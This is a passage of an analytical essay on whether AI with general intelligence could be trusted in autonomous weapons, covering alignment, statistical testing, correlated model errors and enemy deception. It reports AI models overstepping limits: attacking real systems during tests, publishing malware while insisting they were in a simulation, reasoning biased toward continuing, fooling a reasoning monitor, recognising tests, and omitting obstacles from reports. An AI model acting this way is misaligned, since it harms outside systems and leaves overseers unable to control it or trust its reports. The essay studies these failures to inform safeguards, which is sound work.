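Researchers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This was a misunderstanding, like the one behind the F-18 shootdown, rather than a wrong goal. On 18 July, the same model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently while inventing sample content for an exercise. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. In a weapon, such a delay would increase the potential damage.

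More serious incidents had come to light in July. Several Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to recklessness, meaning the models kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers later re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more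 readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

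This finding weakens the case that AGI would improve a weapon's judgement. A weapon might be excellent at telling a school from a barracks when asked, but worse at it when recognising the school would end its mission. One possible safeguard is to have a second copy judge the target without knowing the mission. The second copy would have to see the original images rather than rely on the first copy's reasoning, since Anthropic found that a monitoring system reading Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

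Confusing simulations with reality would be especially dangerous in a weapon. Armies would train it in simulators and test it in exercises, so it would have good reason to wonder which situations were real. If it was biased towards completing its task, it might conclude that real people were part of an exercise.

None of the models in these incidents pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between them and no attempt to hide their actions. One of the models, an internal research version, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although it usually continued when researchers re-ran the situation. The incidents support the fear of a weapon that pursues its mission too hard much more than the fear of one that secretly plans to seize power.

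### Wrong goals and random errors

A misaligned weapon would make the same kind of wrongful attack again and again. Many AI failures are less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from each source. They ran the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one run to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance measures how incoherent the failures are.

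Suppose two weapons each wrongly attack in 10% of the scenes in a test. The first has a 10% chance of attacking in each scene, and by this measure 90% of its error is variance. The second always attacks in the same tenth of the scenes and never in the rest, so none of its error is variance. If the army had the first weapon judge each scene three times and attack only if at least two of the judgements favoured attacking, its error rate would fall to 2.8%, provided the judgements were independent. The same procedure would not reduce the second weapon's error rate.

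Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

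If they are right, isolated errors would remain a problem for AGI weapons, and Bostrom's argument would apply less often. But they measured models from 2025, and later incidents do not entirely fit their findings. The test runs in which Claude models attacked real systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs. Those models pursued one goal for long enough to complete many military missions.

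### Declining a mistaken order

If a weapon can refuse an order to attack a school that its commander has mistaken for a barracks, it can also refuse a sound order because it has misjudged the situation or has other goals. Its commander may be unable to tell why it refused. A weapon that always obeys would be easier to command, but it would follow the mistaken order and destroy the school.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that this conflict is unavoidable. An agent needs autonomy, imagination and flexible planning to be useful in a complicated world, and the same abilities let it deceive and disobey. Minai concludes that people should expect no more alignment from AGI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is "almost always acceptable". This standard is low for a fleet of weapons that makes thousands of decisions a day, because even a small failure rate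 could produce frequent failures.

Minai shows that a capable agent would be able to disobey, but not that it would be inclined to. Hospitals employ surgeons, who know how to poison patients, because there are grounds for trusting them, but nobody has the same grounds for trusting a new kind of weapon.

Armies already accept some disobedience from soldiers. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, orders excuse a soldier's war crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. In most accidents, though, the officer's order would be lawful if the facts were as the officer believes. For these cases, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A soldier who sees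 children in the supposed barracks should therefore stop, and an AGI weapon that did the same would be meeting an existing standard.

Armies can question soldiers who refuse an order and punish them if they were wrong, which discourages careless refusals. Nobody can deter a weapon this way, although engineers can retrain it and then update every copy.

The value of refusals also depends on how rare mistaken orders are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 strike orders are mistaken, and that a weapon refuses 75% of the mistaken orders and 2% of the legitimate ones. It prevents 15 wrongful strikes and blocks about 20 legitimate ones. On these figures, the refusals do more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed legitimate one. But more than half of the refusals are wrong, and officers who noticed this might well demand a weapon that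 simply obeyed.

Asking for confirmation would be a compromise. The same weapon would question about 35 of every 1,000 orders. If officers reconsidered properly and recognised 12 of the 15 mistakes it had caught, they would prevent 12 wrongful strikes and lose no legitimate ones unless the delay spoiled them. But this requires a radio link and time, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for situations where neither is available.

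Another approach is to let the weapon refuse to attack but require it to obey every order to stop. Any refusal then reduces the number of attacks, so a misaligned weapon that kept to this rule could do harm only by failing to fire. In air defence, though, holding fire may let a missile through. The rule also has to work when the weapon's goals are wrong, which is a reason to put it outside the AI's control. For example, a separate timer could disarm the warhead after an hour, without a radio link and whatever the weapon's goals.

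### Whose goals the weapon should share

Making a weapon more faithful to its operators reduces accidents but can make deliberate misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this trade-off for AGI in general. They argue that many current techniques for making models follow instructions plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A misaligned system is hard to use for a crime because nobody can rely on it to carry out a plan, but an aligned one pursues its operators' goals even if those goals are terrible.

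The trade-off depends on whose goals the system shares. A weapon aligned with the officer who launches it would carry out a criminal order, while one aligned with the law of war, or with a wider group of people, might refuse. But the second weapon would sometimes also overrule an officer who was right, so the problem of refusals would return.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares people's goals as they are now, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change when theirs do. If a government agrees to a ceasefire while a drone is in the air, a statically aligned drone might continue the attack its commander wanted an hour earlier, while a dynamically aligned one would turn back once it learned of the ceasefire. However, a system that keeps adopting its operators' latest goals is also more useful to someone carrying out a long criminal plan.

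### Whether more capable weapons would be better aligned

AI may become better aligned as it becomes more capable. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement in its recent models to changes in training.

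The progress has been uneven. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, shows that the model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, about half the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. But the later model Mythos 5 did unusually badly on Anthropic's tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. So greater ability doesn't automatically bring better alignment.

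Expected harm can also rise when misbehaviour becomes less frequent. If the newer models' harmful actions did three times as much damage as those of Mythos 5, a fall in the rate from 80% to 30% would leave expected harm slightly higher. A drone's warhead and ammunition limit this effect, which would be larger for software that could direct other weapons or enter computer networks.

But values may be easier to teach to a system that understands them. Designers of a narrow weapon have to define a hospital through images and rules, whereas they could tell an AGI not to attack hospitals and rely on it to know that this includes a field hospital in a tent. The incidents offer some support for this argument. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 added clues that nobody had authorised its attack, it went ahead much less often, so its understanding of authorisation affected what it did.

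But training still has to make the system act on that understanding, which also helps the system work out what its graders reward. Mythos Preview's disclaimers, which came from an attempt to teach honesty, are an example. A weapon that learned to say the right things about civilians during training might have learned to protect them or only to satisfy the people checking, and testing alone may not reveal which.

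A takeover by a few weapons with human-level AI is implausible, because people could outnumber them, deceive them or shoot them down. Much of the literature on misalignment concerns more capable systems that could outwit everyone. The limits of human-level AI do much less to prevent ordinary accidents, since a weapon can attack the wrong village without outwitting humanity. Its skills could also include those of a capable hacker, so the danger depends heavily on what the army connects it to. A misaligned AGI in a drone with one warhead and no network connection could make one wrongful attack, but in a command system it could order hundreds.

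## Predicting and testing a weapon with general intelligence

According to Scharre, people keep control of an autonomous system in two ways. They predict what it will do, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that they use it only where it behaves properly, and they correct it when it goes wrong. Operators can do little to correct a fast weapon with a jammed radio link, so they depend mostly on prediction.

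### Usually predictable, with unknown limits

Scharre calls the complexity of more capable systems "a double-edged sword", because it lets them handle more situations but makes them harder to predict. To some extent, people delegate so that the system can make decisions they cannot specify in advance. Nobody can predict exactly when a self-driving car will brake or turn in a crowded city. A car that followed a fixed script could not drive there, so the owner has to trust the car to do something acceptable.

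A few days on a test range would expose a weapon that behaves erratically in ordinary conditions, but a weapon that is usually predictable and has unknown limits would pass the same tests. If a crude drone loses its target in fog, its crew can ground it on foggy days. An AGI drone might cope with fog, smoke and snow but fail under some combination of conditions that nobody had identified, so its crew could not know to avoid that combination.

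A predictable weapon can still be unsafe. A landmine is among the most predictable weapons because it explodes when something presses on it, which is also why it kills civilians.

Blanchard and colleagues define the predictability problem as people's limited ability to predict with certainty how an AI system will behave in use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued about this problem in 1960. Blanchard and colleagues add that a machine's hardware and software limit how much it can surprise people. For example, a drone carrying one grenade can do only as much damage as that grenade allows, and only within its flying range. They would consider accepting a highly unpredictable system if its effects were negligible.

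Ordinary software already has more faults than testers can find. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. At that lower rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA removed every known error from the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines, but this took teams of engineers, and Scharre thinks nobody could apply the same method to much larger programs.

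Engineers can read those lines, but a large neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody wrote. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "AI is grown, more than designed," and that the process often surprises developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. It measured reliability separately from accuracy, by checking whether a model gave the same result when it repeated a task, whether it still performed well after small changes such as a reworded instruction, and whether it could predict when it was likely to fail. The study did not test weapons, and stronger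 models have appeared since, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable weapon will also be easier to predict.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can then rule out any failure rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is the value of p for which

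(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone can't show it. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and if the weapon fails once, the number rises to about 47,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed | Time needed |
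|---|---|---|
| 1 wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 30 days, if 1,000 weapons have one encounter each a day |
| 0.235% daily chance of a fleet-wide fault | About 1,275 fleet-days | 3.5 years |
| 0.01% daily chance of a fleet-wide fault | 30,000 fleet-days | 82 years |
| 1 catastrophic error in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | 342 years, if 1,000 aircraft fly without a break |

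The second row is the break-even point from the earlier comparison between a hypothetical AGI fleet and a narrow one. Even an army that already knew everything about the narrow fleet would need three and a half years without a fleet-wide fault to show that the AGI fleet made fewer wrongful attacks on average. A 30-day trial without such a fault would only rule out daily fault probabilities above about 9.5%.

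Fleet-wide faults take so long to rule out because a thousand weapons on patrol provide a thousand chances a day to see an isolated error, but only one to see a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Testers might save time by running a single weapon through 30,000 different simulated days, because if every copy has the same flaw, one copy can reveal it. This would reveal a fault like the F-22's at the date line, provided the simulation included the date line, but not failures that arise only when many weapons interact.

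The last row is the US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which no manufacturer could verify by counting flights. Rabanser and colleagues describe how aviation and nuclear engineers instead model the ways a system can fail and assign a probability to each. If an aircraft crashes only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, it can meet the target even if each system fails once in about 32,000 hours, a rate testers can demonstrate in roughly 95,000 hours. But this calculation only works if the failures are independent. Two copies of one AI model have learned the same mistakes, so adding a second copy gives much less protection than adding a second pump.

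### When the count starts again

Trials without a failure are useful evidence only if the weapon's missions resemble them. Suppose a weapon passed 30,000 trials that covered 99% of the conditions it will meet in war. It might fail every time in the remaining 1%, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the limit the trials seemed to set. More trials of the same kind would not lower it. The F-22's computers failed when it crossed the International Date Line, and years of flights elsewhere might not have revealed the fault.

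An enemy can also change the proportions with a new tactic. If the untested conditions then occur in a third of missions, the limit rises to about a third, even though the weapon is the same. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even when a system works well in testing, its owners do not know what the enemy will do.

Updates cause a similar loss, because a retrained model is in effect a new system. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Anyone who had relied on the older model's record would have expected the opposite. An army that updated its weapons every month would never collect more than about 30 fleet-days on any version. It could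 rerun old tests on each new version, as OpenAI does with attacks that fooled earlier models, but this mainly catches the return of known failures. If the army froze the software, it would keep its record but also its known faults, and the enemy would have longer to study them.

General-purpose models are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the institute did not tell it whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the institute ruled out internet use more explicitly. Commanders write new orders for every mission, and trials with one set of orders may not show how a weapon will respond to another.

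OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that recent models also show signs of recognising tests, so good test results may show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

### Missing evidence from war

As Scharre pointed out in discussing Petrov, developers can test a self-driving car on real streets and judge it by its accidents, but they cannot test a warning system on real surprise attacks. Suppose such a system reports a 70% probability that an attack is under way. Testers could check that figure only against many real cases in which the system reported 70%, to see whether an attack was under way in about seven out of ten, and no such cases exist.

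Ordinary combat provides much more data, but the data often doesn't show whether a decision was correct. Testers can find out whether an object in a picture was a rifle or a rake, but after a strike they may never learn whether the man holding it was a fighter. If the report simply assumes he was, a model trained on such reports will learn the same assumption. Unlike a car crash, which is hard to overlook, a wrongful attack can be recorded as a success.

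Testers could ask the model to explain its behaviour. Scharre doubts this would tell them much, because the explanation may not reflect what happened inside the network. OpenAI's tests support his doubt. When GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning contained less evidence of it than earlier models' reasoning did. When researchers stopped it from writing out any reasoning, it could also do many more tasks than its predecessors. If a model can reach an answer without written steps, it may not rely on those steps even when it writes them.

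People's accounts are unreliable too, as the false altitude reports on the Vincennes showed. Investigators of an AGI weapon would likewise want records of what its sensors detected and what it did, alongside its own account.

A mathematical proof of safe behaviour would avoid the need to count trials. Some researchers have argued that such a proof is impossible in principle, citing results from the 1930s and 1950s which show that no general procedure can decide certain questions about every possible program, such as whether it will ever stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that one of these results, Rice's theorem, does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so proof is not necessarily impossible. In any case, an army would need a proof about only one weapon.

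The practical obstacle is larger. Fox notes that certainty requires a formal proof based on descriptions of the system and the desired behaviour. To prove that a weapon will never attack a hospital, someone would have to define "hospital" mathematically in terms of what a camera records. It is much easier to prove that a timer will disarm a warhead after an hour.

### Questioning and simulating an AGI

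Testers could also question a weapon with AGI, which they cannot do with a narrow weapon. Before a mission, an officer could ask what it would do if it found a school bus parked beside a target radar, then ask again with an ambulance in place of the bus or a command post in place of the radar. Each question would take little time, and testers could compare the answers with the weapon's behavior in simulations of the same scenes. A match would be encouraging, though only for the scenes tested, and a mismatch would show that the answers were a poor guide to the weapon's behavior.

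Developers already run large simulations of how their models will be used. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own past work and had the new model continue each conversation from just before the final turn. Another model imitated the software tools, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks at level 3 or above, a range that includes deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model reached level 4, the grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

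The monitor found no level 4 cases in 54,218 tasks, so by the 3/n rule the upper limit on their rate is about 1 in 18,000. If the monitor notices only half of such cases, the limit doubles to about 1 in 9,000. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge was shown pairs of records and asked to pick the genuine one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Even so, OpenAI later added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

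OpenAI's method is the best available template for testing an AGI weapon, and an army could use it to run millions of missions. But OpenAI started from real tasks of the kind its model would later do. An army would have recordings from older weapons and past wars, and it would have to invent the rest, including the enemy.

An AGI could also report its doubts, as Bundy wanted AI systems to do, so its operators would not have to know all its limits themselves. If it misjudged 1 target in 1,000 but noticed that it was unsure in 90% of those cases and held fire, its rate of wrongful attacks would fall to 1 in 10,000. To check the 90% figure, testers would need to examine many mistakes, and collecting 100 would take about 100,000 judgements, which is manageable in a simulator but hardly on a test range.

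A model also has to express more doubt in the cases it is likely to get wrong. A model that is wrong one time in ten and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its record, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify the errors. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether a model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The model also has to report problems honestly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a passage in which OpenAI states that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

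Scharre suggests a use that depends less on the model's knowledge of itself. When a warning system raises an alarm, officers could ask an AI trained for the purpose to argue that the alarm is false. Its explanations might be that someone has loaded a training tape or that the missile is a research rocket. Officers can check these explanations, so the model can be useful even if nobody knows how it produced them.

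### What trust in soldiers rests on

Armies give weapons to people they cannot test exhaustively. If an officer makes 300 sound decisions under observation, the 3/n rule implies only that the officer's error rate is probably below 1 in 100. No army could field soldiers if it required 30,000 error-free trials from each of them, so requiring that only of machines may look like a double standard.

Commanders trust other people partly because they are similar to them. They know from their own lives what fear, tiredness and loyalty do to people, so they can guess how another person will handle an order such as "defend yourself but don't start a war" in a situation neither of them has imagined. Some of this ability to predict might carry over to an AGI that had learned from human writing. A commander who understood its goals could predict that it would avoid a school without knowing what route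 it would take. But the guesses would be least reliable for mistakes that no person would make. Scharre was concerned less that the network that saw animals in static made errors than that the errors were completely alien to people.

Armies also have centuries of experience with soldiers, so they know roughly how often people panic, disobey or shoot the wrong person. This helps them predict how a new recruit with a short record might behave, but they would have no comparable experience with the first AGI weapon.

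Giving responsibility gradually carries over better from soldiers to machines. A soldier begins under close supervision and earns more freedom over the years. An army could start an AGI drone on unarmed patrols, then let it attack only radars on empty stretches of coast, and give it more freedom as its record grew. The machine has an advantage here, because a thousand copies gather experience of a single system a thousand times as fast, while one sergeant's good record is little evidence about the next sergeant. An army could therefore come to know how often an AGI makes isolated errors better than it knows this about any soldier. But an update may change the weapon enough that its record no longer applies, whereas a soldier remains the same person from year to year.

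Armies have two other reasons to trust soldiers that apply less to machines. They can punish a careless soldier, and they can tolerate a higher error rate in each soldier partly because soldiers' errors are mostly independent, whereas all the machines in a fleet can share the same fault.

Trust in trained people is sometimes mistaken, too. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the lost readings within eleven seconds. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre uses the crash to show how opaque automation confuses its operators, but it also shows that experienced people have unknown limits. Armies accept those limits in soldiers, which is a reason to judge an AGI by the same outcomes, but evidence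 about how the AGI would perform is still missing.

### Models accredited for one purpose

The former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, would avoid much of this problem by giving the work to specialised models. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the former official accepts that a general model might coordinate a workflow, but says "expert" models or simple functions should do the work, after testers have accredited each for its function. Testers would accredit a model for a specific use, with statistics on its quality and accuracy in mission conditions, and would not approve it for government use in general.

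This approach is easier to test statistically. Testers can list most of the conditions that matter to software that recognises one type of radar, and they can collect 30,000 examples with known answers, but nobody can draw up a comparable list for behaving sensibly in war. The software also has fewer ways to surprise its operators, and it can stay unchanged while engineers update other parts of the weapon.

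The Cipher Brief's further claim that the best-performing AI is the safest AI is less convincing. Rabanser and colleagues found that an accurate model can still be unreliable, so an accreditation based on accuracy alone could approve a weapon that fails rarely but without warning. Specialised models are also brittle, even after accreditation. The Patriot's software, for example, might have passed a fair test of the criteria that the Tornado matched. The coordinating model needs testing as well, because it determines when to use each specialised part and what to do with the result.

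The two approaches could be combined in a weapon that fired only when an accredited recogniser and an AGI both approved the attack. The AGI could then block attacks but not cause one by itself, so for any given set of scenes, the weapon would make no more wrongful attacks than the recogniser would alone, however strangely the AGI behaved. However, the weapon would miss more targets.

This guarantee is incomplete if the AGI also flies the drone, because the AGI then decides which scenes the recogniser examines and how often. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a recogniser that examines 10,000 independent harmless scenes has a 63% chance of approving at least one of them. An AGI determined to attack something could keep presenting scenes until the recogniser approved one. The designers would have to limit the number of scenes examined as well as the number of shots fired.

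## Shared faults, enemy deception and fast interactions between machines

A fleet can fail badly even if each of its weapons performs well in tests. The weapons may all share the same rare flaw, an enemy may find a trick that works on all of them, or they may react to other machines faster than people can follow.

### Variety among soldiers

Scharre calls human mistakes idiosyncratic because people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions. If a thousand soldiers saw the same suspicious truck, some would fire, some would wait and some would ask a sergeant.

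This variety protects an army less when a task is hard for everyone in the same way. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without talking to each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

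Copies of one AI model vary far less than people do, but a fleet-wide failure also needs a common trigger, such as a software update, a change of season or a new enemy decoy. A thousand copies on patrol look at a thousand different scenes, so a flaw in recognising ambulances in snow affects only the weapons that encounter an ambulance in snow. Engineers call multiple failures from a shared cause a common-mode failure. In 2011, for example, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

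### How often models make the same mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how similar the errors are between copies of a model. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59.

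A standard formula converts a correlation r into the number of independent judges that a group of N is worth:

independent judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Thirty copies with a correlation of 0.91 are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. In practice, averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

People's errors appear to be more varied than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the outcomes of 568 questions about world events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasting crowds had typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

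| Who answers | Correlation of errors | Independent judges that 30 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, estimating numbers | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, estimating numbers | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Models from three companies, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| People, forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 8 |

None of these tasks involved identifying targets, and Spiro's models date from the GPT-4o era. Image recognition is closer to what a weapon does, and the results there are similar. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models answering questions about pictures were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

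Greater ability may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. If this trend continues, AGIs from rival developers would make few mistakes but tend to make the same ones.

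Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how such figures should be read. Models may fail on the same question because it is hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from how many models failed, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot common to all the models.

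The weapons fail together under either explanation, so the difference doesn't matter to the people under attack, but it does affect the comparison with soldiers. Soldiers would often misjudge a scene that is hard for anyone, so replacing them with machines would lose little. But if the scene is hard only for models, an army that replaced its soldiers would lose the people who would have held fire.

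### Mixing models

One proposed remedy is to use several different models. They could all judge each target and vote, or different weapons could carry different models.

The evidence on voting is mixed. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that a panel of independently trained models picked the right answer to 57% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 37% for a majority vote among repeated answers from one model. The competition had only 30 problems, and on graduate-level science questions the gain was small enough to be due to chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted those that were right.

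Having several models vote on an answer works well in mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken models rarely agree. A weapon's final decision is whether to attack or hold fire, so models that decide wrongly will all give the same answer. Voting is therefore likely to help less with weapons than with mathematics.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI programmers. They tested 48 AI-written versions of the launch program on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the wrong circle around three points. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case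 from 10,469 for a single version to 419 for a trio. Voting protected against the rare, very bad program but not against the mistake that many programs shared.

A person may be a better second judge than another model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and models nearly 4,000 tasks, such as spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by an AI. The correlation between the errors of two leading models was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

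Suppose a weapon wrongly approves an attack in 1% of harmless scenes and fires only if a second judge with the same error rate agrees. If their errors were independent, the rate of wrongful attacks would fall to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.60, it would fall only to about 0.6%, and with the person's correlation of 0.41, to about 0.4%. The person would therefore prevent more of the errors than the more correlated judge, but far fewer than an independent one.

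That advantage depends on the person judging independently. Groups of three people working without AI help were right on 37% of the tasks that the model Claude Sonnet got wrong. When people first saw a list of possible answers from the model, the figure was 21%. Shi and colleagues did not design this comparison to prove cause and effect, but it suggests that an officer should examine the original images before seeing the weapon's conclusion.

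Spreading different models across a fleet also limits the harm from a single fault. If the 1,000 weapons in the earlier fleet example carried five models, 200 weapons each, a fault in one model would cause 800 wrongful attacks instead of 4,000. Any of the five models could develop a fault, so the average number of wrongful attacks would stay the same if all five were equally good. The worst day would be much less bad, provided the faults were independent. But the army would have to test five models instead of one, and some of them would presumably be worse than the best available.

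Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no statistically clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Measuring how differently the models behave is more promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared patterns in the text that 38 models wrote. The pairs whose text differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. An army could use such a measure to choose its models, but it could confirm their independence only in situations it had thought to test.

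AGI weapons might also discuss a doubtful target by radio, as soldiers do. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model debate their answers for three rounds, the disagreement within each group shrank by 93%, but the copies' shared error hardly changed. A commander would therefore have little reason to feel reassured if the weapons agreed after a discussion.

### Deceiving a weapon that understands language

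Enemies try to make weapons fail, and Scharre distinguishes three methods: breaking into the software, feeding it false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour. He argues that people have some natural resistance to such attacks. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will suspect a ruse, and one who receives the coordinates of his own base as a target will assume an error.

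An AGI should be able to do the same. It might also notice that a tank has left no tracks and has had no crew near it for three days, and conclude that it is an inflatable decoy. A narrow system that has learned only what tanks look like would attack it.

General intelligence improves a weapon's judgement by letting it use messages, signs, local history and argument, but an enemy can forge all of these. A narrow drone that takes in only camera images cannot be deceived by a false report.

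Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, showed that false information can distort a simulated stock market. Language models, which could see an estimate of an asset's true value, traded it alongside programs that bought and sold at random. When the models also read ordinary market commentary, every order they placed moved the price towards the true value. When the researchers replaced the commentary with eight messages that all claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders, which could not read the messages.

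Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the three models and did worst, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The messages included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than believing the claim. The test was also harsh because the models had little means of checking the figure, whereas a weapon could compare a report with its own sensor readings.

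Armies can guard against forged orders by making a weapon accept only those with a cryptographic signature, which an enemy cannot forge without stealing the key, but no signature can establish whether a man waving a white cloth really means to surrender. The designers could make the weapon ignore everything except signed orders and a few sensors, but it would then lose much of the context that was supposed to make it safer than a narrow weapon. Making the weapon too quick to classify behaviour as a trick is also dangerous, because it may then dismiss a real surrender.

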